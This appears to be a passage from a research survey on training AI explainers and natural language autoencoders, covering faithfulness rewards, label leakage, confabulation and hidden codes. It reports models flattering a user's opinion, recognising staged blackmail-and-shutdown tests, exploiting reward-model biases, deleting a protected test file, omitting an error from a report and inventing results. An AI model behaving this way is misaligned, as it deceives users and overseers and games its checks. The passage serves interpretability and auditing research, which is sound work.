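When the explainer and the target are separate, the developer can freeze the target and train only the explainer. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for image classifiers in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*. Their explainer, the "speaker", outputs a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as "yellow belly: yes". The reader, or "listener", is a second network that sees only the claims and guesses which class the classifier chose.

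The explainer writes four candidate lists for each image, and each list gets a score:

$$\frac{\text{true positive claims} + 0.4 \times \text{true negative claims}}{\text{all claims}} + 0.2 \times P(\text{reader picks the classifier's class})$$

Each claim states that a feature is present (a positive claim) or absent (a negative claim). Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to make the better list in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The reader trains on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats. The baselines are an explainer trained only on the truth of its claims and V-IP, an earlier method that chooses the most informative claims one at a time.

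| Images | Classes | Claims | Truth only | V-IP | Truth and reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.5% | 26.2% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 12 | 33.7% | 51.1% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.6% | not tested | 98.7% |

The percentages show how often the reader picked the classifier's class. V-IP did better than the new method when explanations were longer.

The score includes a check on truth, which is rare in these experiments. Claims about the birds were about as accurate with the reader's reward as without it, but claims about the X-rays were less accurate with it. The score's weights allow this drop in accuracy. In a list of four claims, a true negative claim adds 0.1 to the score, so replacing it with a false claim raises the total score if the change increases the reader's probability of the right class by more than 0.5. Replacing a true positive claim,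 which adds 0.25, never raises the total, because the reader's part of the score can't exceed 0.2.

The check also tests whether a claim is true of the image, not whether the classifier used the feature it describes. "Black forehead" can be true of a goldfinch and help the reader guess "goldfinch" even if the classifier ignored the forehead. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could count only claims about features shown to affect the classifier's predictions.

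Malladi and Srivastava, in *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, reward free text instead. They trained OPeX, an explainer with eight billion parameters, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward measures how well an explanation reproduces the target's predictions, both on the examples it was written from (*recoverability*) and on unseen examples (*simulatability*). OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, and its explanations beat those written by people, by GPT-4o and by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In a user study, people classified examples 15% more accurately with OPeX's explanations than with those from competent baselines.

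The drop from 0.99 to 0.85 shows why it is important to test on unseen examples. Malladi and Srivastava define *behavioural* faithfulness as reflecting and predicting what the target does, so a high score counts as faithfulness by definition. The result is strong for prediction, but it doesn't show whether OPeX gives the target's actual reasons.

### Training a model to explain itself

The largest experiment of this kind trains a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) take multiple-choice questions with two options and add a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The simulator reads the question with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and must predict the model's answer without the cue. To predict correctly, it has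 to detect whether the cue changed the answer.

If the simulator guesses wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to get a correct guess. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Examples count more when the reasoning changed whether the simulator guessed correctly.

Cues change only a minority of answers, so a simulator that always guessed "no influence" would look accurate. Hase and Potts therefore report

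$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}$$

where recall is the share of real influences that the simulator detects. Always guessing "no influence" scores 0. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On the sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false positives below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. Simply asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well. The best prompt described the whole test to the model and still fell about 25 points short of training.

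One trained model had to say whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, after the user had suggested it wasn't. In its reasoning, the model argued that eating it was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Before training, its reasoning had reached the user's answer without attributing it to the user's opinion.

This is good evidence of informing, because the researchers can establish what the simulator must infer by running the model with and without the cue and seeing whether the answer changes. The skill also carried over to cues and datasets that were not in the training set, but not to cues *against* an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. The score for those cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the same model's score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

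The results were much weaker when the second question was an ordinary variation on the first, for example with "most" changed to "least". Simulator accuracy rose by about two points, but did not rise at all on general-knowledge questions. A further experiment, which put the cue in the second question and left it out of the first, suggests why. The model learned to describe in advance how it would treat a cue, but could only guess which cue to discuss. A model can learn to disclose a factor when the test makes clear which one matters, but learning to disclose whatever might matter is much harder. An auditor who has never thought of postcodes needs the model to mention them without being asked.

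Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward explanations without using a simulator. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model decides that Jordan is being helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted, the model might decide that Jordan wants the credit. The explanation receives a reward of 1 if it mentions the insertion when the decision changed, or omits it when the decision didn't, and 0 otherwise. The decision changes in half the examples, so always mentioning the insertion gets no more reward than never mentioning it.

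They trained two eight-billion-parameter models with GRPO and measured the correlation between influence and mention, which was near zero for untrained models. For inserted words, it rose to 0.54 with Llama 3.1 and 0.40 with Qwen3, and for hints about the user's opinion, it rose to 0.66 and 0.61. The paper reports the same two figures for hints, matching to three decimal places, for supervised training on a different task, predicting whether a hint had changed the decision. That may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on. The supervised models could often detect an influence but still left it out of their explanations.

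Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward. The models did not start copying large parts of the question to mention the right word by luck, but they did start writing shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name something irrelevant, but they give a reader less context. A mention counts if the inserted word or a variant of it appears, so "the word 'secretly' makes no difference" would presumably earn the reward too, and the length and copying checks would miss it.

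The clearest negative result comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), which also uses a reward without a reader. A model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. A correct decision earns 1, or 1.3 if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed the decision. The larger reward is based on the idea that reasoning which affects the decision is more likely to be the real reason for it.

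The bonus made no measurable difference to decision quality. On a measure that weights both kinds of decision equally, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for correct decisions alone, and 0.549 after training with the bonus. Repeating the same training with different random seeds produced larger differences than these. The bonus also did not make decisions depend more on the reasoning. Mendi and Bent found a likely cause when they replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which changed even more decisions than cutting it had. The model needs *some* reasoning to decide sensibly and speaks up almost every time without it, so rewarding it for depending on its reasoning mostly rewards it for depending on the format.

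Meanwhile, the stated reasons improved by another standard. The share that named the correct kind of reason for speaking up rose from 38% to 47%, but Mendi and Bent found no sign that the model represented the stated reason before it began to write. Anyone grading the explanations for good sense would have seen progress. This failure doesn't count against rewarding a reader's predictions, which Mendi and Bent didn't try, but it shows how easily a plausible proxy can miss its target. Their warning about random seeds also applies to other work. Hase and Potts ran each experiment with five seeds, but Cheah and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling test examples, which doesn't capture differences between training runs.

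### Scoring well without informing the reader

Label leakage is still the simplest way to earn a prediction reward. In the experiment by Teneggi and colleagues, the reader only has to name the class that the classifier chose, so an explanation that reveals the label is all the reader needs. After training, explanations of birds in the same class resembled each other more than the human annotations of those birds did. Teneggi and colleagues suggest that the explainer may be converging on a single description for each label. Such a description amounts to naming the class, so it tells a reader what the classifier decided but little about how the particular picture led to that decision.

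A reward for explanations that support the answer has a similar weakness. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) measures an explanation's consistency, meaning how strongly it favours the model's prediction, and reports that more than 62% of explanations lacked it. Preference optimisation improved consistency by 43% to 292%, depending on the model, but improved faithfulness by at most 9.7%. Human graders may reinforce the problem. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

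Testing the reader on a second question stops an explainer from earning the reward by restating its first answer, but the explainer can still state its answer to the second. In the doughnut case, the model did this by arguing for "yes" before it switched to "no". That leak was useful, because an auditor would want to know the model's answer without the user's opinion. Leakage is a fault only when the reader could get the leaked answer without the information the explanation was supposed to convey. Asking several second questions about each explanation would help, since one leaked answer would then cover only a small part of the test. But the questions must stay close to the original. Mayne and colleagues describe a test in which a model has explained that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the reader must predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.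 The correct prediction depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* lets the reader answer that the explanation doesn't settle such questions.

An explainer can also adapt to the habits of one machine reader. In the bird experiment, the reader identified every American goldfinch from the trained explanations, while people choosing among five species were right 52% of the time. The explanations mentioned a yellow belly and a black eye, but not the black wings and forehead that set the goldfinch apart from another yellow bird on the list. The reader had trained alongside the explainer, so it could learn which combinations of claims went with which species. The 40 people had only a short introduction to the five species.

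Machines and people read differently even without joint training. When Hase and colleagues compared themselves with their simulator, they were better at predicting people's answers and the simulator was better at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of 12.8 points. They expected joint training to widen such gaps. A developer can detect this by training with one simulator and testing with others, preferably from different families, as Mayne and colleagues do when they average over five predictors. Agreement among several language models is weaker evidence than a test with people, since the models may share tendencies.

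When a model explains itself, training can also raise the score by changing the model's behaviour to fit the explanation. Suppose the bank trains its loan model to explain its own decisions. If the explanations cite only income but the decisions also depend on postcodes, training could add postcodes to the explanations or make the model stop using them. Most people would welcome the second change, but the reward would be just as high if the model adopted a cruder rule that is easy to describe, such as refusing everyone under 25.

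Hase and Potts used ordinary second questions on four datasets. On two of them, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Hase and Potts also describe how their reward can make a model more susceptible to cues. An explanation can correct the simulator only if the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which usually happens when a cue has changed the model's answer. The examples that count most in training are therefore ones where the model followed the cue and said so, and training on them teaches the model to do both. They gave these examples a weight of five, which kept the cues' influence roughly constant for large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence. A lower weight can reduce it and also improve the simulator's accuracy.

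Cheah and colleagues face a related problem. They checked only once, before training, which insertions changed the model's decisions, so if the decisions shift during training, the reward is still based on the old labels. They note that part of their improvement may come from decisions drifting towards those labels, but they did not measure the drift.

Whether such changes matter depends on the purpose. A developer who will deploy the retrained model needs explanations that are true of that model, even if they were false of the earlier one, but retraining is a problem for a developer who wants to investigate an existing model, because it changes the model being studied. Freezing the target, as in the work on image classifiers, removes the problem. When the target and explainer are the same model, the developer can compare its decisions before and after training. To keep the model's answers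 stable, Hase and Potts trained on some of its original answers to questions without cues, and found that accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. But accuracy alone is a weak check, because a model can change many of its answers and still get the same number right.

### Mechanisms that make the same predictions

Even if the target is frozen, nothing leaks, and explanations that work for one simulator work for all of them, a perfect prediction score would not establish how the target reaches its decisions.

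Suppose every test applicant with an income above the bank's threshold has a permanent job contract, and nobody below the threshold has one. "It approves people with high incomes" and "it approves people with permanent contracts" then lead the reader to the same predictions. Both explanations get the same score under any rule that uses only those predictions, even a strictly proper one, so the reward cannot favour the true explanation. Training will settle on whichever one the explainer is more likely to write, which is probably the one that sounds more like banking. If two explanations lead to different predictions on a share $\varepsilon$ of the test cases, their average accuracy can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The developer can distinguish the income explanation from the contract explanation by adding applicants with high incomes and temporary contracts.

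More tests don't always reveal which rule a model uses. One model might subtract an applicant's debts from their income and approve if the result is above 0. Another might divide income by debts and approve if the result is above 1. These rules give the same decision for anyone with debts, so no number of tests on such applicants can distinguish them. The difference would matter to someone editing the model. Raising the threshold by 0.1 would require income to exceed debts by more than ten pence in the first model, if it counts in pounds, and by more than 10% in the second.

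Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standards of interpretability research guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour. The loan example shows that a standard that only requires predicting outputs does not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field is prone to false discoveries partly because it neglects this issue. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper points to similar results in AI, where several popular methods, including some that test for causes, can produce plausible explanations of untrained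 networks with random weights.

A prediction test gives some protection against this. An explanation that lets a reader predict a random network's outputs contains information, because even a random network responds to inputs in a regular way. But an explainer could describe such a network as "weighing the applicant's risk" and earn the full reward if that description happened to predict the network's decisions, even though the network does no such weighing.

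The paper recommends treating an explanation as a hypothesis, testing it against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain the result is. A developer could test an explainer this way by writing several rival accounts of the target and checking whether the trained explanation predicts better than all of them. The substitution test by Mayne and colleagues is a comparison of this kind, with another model's explanation as the rival, and the margin was small. If two accounts predict equally well on every input anyone can construct, the developer has to look inside the target, for instance by changing an internal quantity that one account names and checking whether the target's decision changes as that account implies.

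## Training experiments that reward the reconstruction of internal states

Rewarding an explainer for describing the target's internal state might distinguish between explanations that lead to the same predictions, because different calculations usually produce different activations. The most developed method of this kind is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic and published in May 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models and also uses NLAs to audit new models before release.

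### From numbers to words and back

An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the target, which training leaves unchanged. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text. Language models first convert each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, so the developers can put an activation in place of one word and ask the verbaliser for four or five snippets describing it. The *reconstructor* reads those snippets, without the original text, and estimates the activation.

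Write $h$ for the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ for the description and $\hat h(z)$ for the reconstruction. The verbaliser's reward is the squared error with a minus sign:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

The verbaliser writes descriptions of many activations, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with small reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time, so it keeps relearning which activations go with which words. In persuasion theory's terms, the reconstructor is close to a Bayesian reader who knows the explainer's disclosure policy.

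Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. This score does not measure whether a person understands the description or whether the description is true.

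### Where the readable English comes from

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word, so the researchers first trained both models on examples. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with gains that slowed because FVE grew with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

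In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE kept rising, so text that no person can read is able to earn this reward. To keep the verbaliser near its starting point, the researchers also subtract a penalty for drifting from it. In its usual form, the penalty is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid h)}{\pi_0(z \mid h)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the current verbaliser gives to the description, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting version, and $\beta$ sets the strength. A description that the starting version would almost never write is expensive. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a $\beta$ of 0.01 when they trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

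The verbaliser can also score well by copying the original text instead of describing anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some of this, but the verbaliser can't copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the texts are longer. Copying a short passage may be enough, though. Bazzani and Mossing built a variant that reads 12 neighbouring activations. It reached an FVE of about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted about 11 tokens in a row on average. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64.

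The summaries and the penalty keep the descriptions readable, but neither favours true ones. Claude could read the texts but not the target's activations, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might be processing, as *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out. The verbaliser learned from roughly half a million of these summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and later experiments change the summaries to test their effect.

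### What training improved

Nobody has a full list of what an activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information they could expect to find there. The tests included using the descriptions to classify the text, pick its true continuation, and work out whether the marks beside the options in a multiple-choice quiz indicated right or wrong answers. Scores on all five tests rose during training for NLAs built on three Claude models, but some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, classification accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of that ability came from imitating Claude's summaries, before the reconstruction reward had any effect.

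The Opus 4.6 NLA also had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training and the best scores on four of the five tests. The targets differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat FVE as a measure of how much a reader learns.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the whole text would probably do well on these tests too. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for things that the target doesn't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B essays, blog posts and book extracts and asked for the writer's native language, the writer's age group or the period of the book. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions can evidently reveal information that the target has but doesn't state.

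In 12 training runs, scores on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved sharply over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. By round 500, scores on two tests had fallen back, although the reward was still rising. One test covered the period of the book, and the other covered whether a description named a plausible method for a maths problem that the target had answered without written working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces text that helps auditors but adds little to the reconstruction with text that adds more. Descriptions of the loan model could lose the bank's postcode rule in the same way. If postcodes accounted for 1% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving them out would lower FVE by at most 0.01.

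A correct description of the target's state also may not faithfully explain its behaviour, because an activation can contain information the target never uses. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by showing Qwen 30 questions with the right option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run the question without the mark. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes they made to the NLA helped. One possible reason is that activations contain little about what the target would have done otherwise.

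Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have some causal evidence. The target model, Opus 4.6, completes a couplet about grabbing a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentions a rabbit before that line begins. They changed the description to be about a mouse and cheese, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the target's own activation. When they added the difference at sufficient strength, the target stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Still, this is better evidence that the target was using the described plan than any reconstruction score could be.

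### Hidden codes and bad writing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for information hidden in the phrasing, the problem that the Alignment Research Center raised. They shuffled the order of the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French, then measured how well the reconstructor still did. These changes should break a code based on word order or word choice. FVE dropped only slightly after each change, and the drop did not grow during training. The researchers still expect that enough optimisation would eventually produce a code.

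Two other rewrites, one that condensed the description to two or three sentences and one that removed its contradictions, did much more damage. Both take out information, so the result isn't clear evidence of a code. It does suggest that contradictory statements can help the reconstructor, which may be one reason writing quality declined steadily during training. The developers had also based the reward on the logarithm of the error instead of the error itself, and informal experiments suggested that dropping the logarithm gives better writing at the same FVE.

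### Why false details survive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims in each description that could be checked against the original text. These included broad themes, named entities, and specific details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that it concerns the Joseon dynasty, and an entity claim that it names King Jungjong. Thematic claims were right more often than specific details. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, but most were still related to the text. For example, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source on the right dynasty that the text did not mention.

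In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, counting a claim as supported only if the text states or implies it. They checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. Yet a separate language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. The different targets and standards may explain why the share rose in their study but stayed flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

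Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Training that rewards reconstruction should therefore favour true claims, and the researchers say that one might have expected confabulation to fall.

A simplified example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a text mentions one of 20 kings, all equally likely, and each king corresponds to his own direction in the activation, at right angles to the others and of length 1. The verbaliser can read the activation only well enough to name the right king 20% of the time, and the reconstructor has learned this. To minimise squared error, the reconstructor outputs the average of the possible activations, weighted by their probabilities $p_k$. The expected error is then $1 - \sum p_k^2$. If the description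 says only "a king", the error is

$$1 - 20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^2 = 0.95$$

and if it names the verbaliser's best guess, the error is

$$1 - 0.2^2 - 19 \times \left(\tfrac{0.8}{19}\right)^2 \approx 0.93$$

So naming a king earns more reward on average than making a vaguer statement that is always true, even though the name is wrong four times out of five. Deleting the name when it is right raises the error from 0.67 to 0.95, while deleting it when it is wrong lowers the error from 0.99 to 0.95. Here too, true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, but the verbaliser can't keep only the true ones because it can't identify them. In practice, a wrong king can also help to convey the right dynasty, which would explain why deleting false but relevant claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

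An honest hedge, such as "perhaps Jungjong, one chance in five", would receive the same reward as the bare name, since the reconstructor already discounts the name. With the rewards equal, the choice between them depends on the penalty for drifting, which favours the style of Claude's summaries. The instructions for those summaries invited Claude to include specific examples from the text. The verbaliser can't see the text as Claude could, so imitating the summaries probably taught it to write quotations whether or not the activation contained the words.

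The reconstructor learns how far to trust each kind of statement, but a person reading the description for the first time may take the king's name literally. The test scores show that readers do learn more about the target's state, so NLA training is not persuasion in the narrow sense of raising the score without improving accuracy. But it makes the text more informative to a practised reader without making its statements true.

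### The model that replied in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka in an English message and got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had settled on Russian as the user's first language.

To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then counted mentions of each language in the descriptions of five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This pattern suggested that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English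 but the reply left in the original language. Finally, the researchers searched for such examples and found them.

The last check is the strongest because the training data exist independently of the NLA's output. A false description would probably not have led the researchers to the faulty examples, although only retraining without those examples would establish that they caused the behaviour.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

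Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it misbehaves in staged scenarios. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the testers see whether it resorts to blackmail. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion, but one NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

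To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted a response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that 16% of responses were test-aware in a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

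No one can observe what the model took the situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of test awareness changed when it should. Besides comparing tests with real use, they added a pattern associated with being tested to the target's activations, or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose when they added the pattern and fell when they subtracted it, in all six tests they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were within the noise.

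Some of this evidence might instead reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge. It is itself a copy of Claude, and it might recognise traces of an exam question in an activation even if the target had not concluded that it was being tested. More realistic prompts would lower the score under either explanation. The experiment that altered the activations is harder to explain this way, since changing a specific internal pattern changed the descriptions to match. The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model openly stated, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

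A separate experiment used a model whose underlying motive the researchers already knew. Other researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals.

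### Trusting themes over details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and checking important findings by other methods. They tested the advice about repetition by describing the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. But they could establish this only for claims about the text. Auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning, where there is usually nothing to check a claim against. The same error can also recur at every token if the verbaliser tends to make it.

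An audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 relied on this advice. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that the model had deleted a test file after being told not to modify such files. At about 10% of the tokens, the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader who might penalise the deletion. Using a second method, which breaks activations down into a fixed set of learned concepts, Anthropic found signs that the model knew it was breaking a rule, but none that it was reasoning about a grader. Anthropic was still inclined to trust the NLA because the theme recurred so often, and suggested that the second method might have missed it. That may be right, but the model's instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the recurring theme of grading could also have come from that text.

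By July 2026, Anthropic was running NLAs on a large scale. A Claude-based investigator reads the NLA descriptions alongside each conversation and looks for differences between the model's internal state and what it wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups. The Claude Opus 5 system card describes an expense audit in which the model counted one receipt twice. The model planned in its visible reasoning to note the overlap, but its final report didn't mention it. The NLA's descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care", though nothing in the task referred to a grader.

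Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case that is easier to check. The model reported results from a simulation of a browser game, and the NLA's descriptions indicated that it had never run one. The session had no tools for running code, so the results were certainly invented. The transcript can't confirm that the model internally represented this as it wrote. Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Qwen offer some reassurance on that point, because when the model had not made anything up, descriptions wrongly indicated a fabrication only about 1% of the time.

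Claude wrote the summaries used to train the verbaliser, the verbaliser is a copy of Claude, and Claude reads and groups the results. A shared tendency to see graders in ordinary tasks could pass through all three stages, and the first independent check on it would be the people who review the groups.

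## Tests of whether the reconstruction reward makes explanations true

The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder learns its English by imitating summaries that Claude wrote. In 2026, researchers tested whether the reconstruction reward favours true descriptions by making those summaries false on purpose and seeing whether training corrected them. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and code that Anthropic had released. They told Claude to work out what a model would attend to in each text, and then to write something related but completely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. A control run differed only in using ordinary summaries.

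The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into single claims and judge each claim against its text, giving partial credit to claims that were partly right.

| Summaries at the start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Claims true of the text before | Claims true of the text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
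| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false summaries made reconstruction worse at first, but reinforcement learning removed nearly all of this disadvantage. At the end, 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions were still false about the text. In the control run, the descriptions became less accurate as the reconstructions improved.

The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, such as a mention of dogs when the text is about greyhounds. The word usually means that an explanation seems right to a reader. The researchers avoid "true" because a claim can fit the text and still be wrong about the model's computation, which nobody can check directly.

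### What the reward removes

Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of nonsense. In one run, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbaliser learned to end every description the same way, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of each summary, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps, but in only 0.6% after 200.

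The reconstruction reward removes text that is useless for reconstruction, such as a sentence that is the same for every activation, which gives the reconstructor no information and uses up part of a 150-token limit. But a false statement can be useful if it changes with the activation. For example, if the verbaliser writes about Portuguese fishing villages whenever the text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn that the villages stand for textiles.

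The researchers suggest two explanations for the high FVE of the false descriptions. The first is that a small amount of truth is enough. Claude kept quoting the last word of each text correctly even when told to lie, and earlier work had found that the part of a description about the last word matters most for reconstruction. Training from ordinary summaries cut down to that part still gave an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can decode. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers written by another model picks up that model's favourite animal. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

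This was one small, fairly old model, trained on 20,000 documents compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its rate of false claims also stayed flat during training, so the decline in the control run may not generalize. But a single pair of runs is enough to show that two autoencoders can earn almost the same reward even when one makes true claims roughly ten times as often as the other.

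### Why any consistent code earns the same reward

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together. Suppose an autoencoder describes the bank's loan model correctly. Now change the verbaliser so that it swaps the words "income" and "postcode" in its descriptions, and change the reconstructor so that it swaps them back before reading. Every reconstruction is as good as before, but an auditor who reads the descriptions as ordinary English now believes that the bank lends mainly by postcode.

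Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any relabelling that keeps different texts different. Write $V$ for the verbaliser, $R$ for the reconstructor, $\sigma$ for the relabelling and $\circ$ for "applied after". Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

so a score that depends only on the round trip from activation to text and back cannot change. What a reader learns does change, because it depends on whether the reader gives the words the same meaning as the pair does. It follows that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader of the descriptions will believe the truth.

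In practice, a pair that swapped its words would incur the penalty for drifting from its starting version. Only that penalty and the starting summaries therefore keep the words to their ordinary meanings, and if the summaries were false, both would help preserve the falsehoods. The proof also leaves open whether, among the autoencoders that training actually produces, those that reconstruct better tend to give truer explanations, which only experiments can settle.

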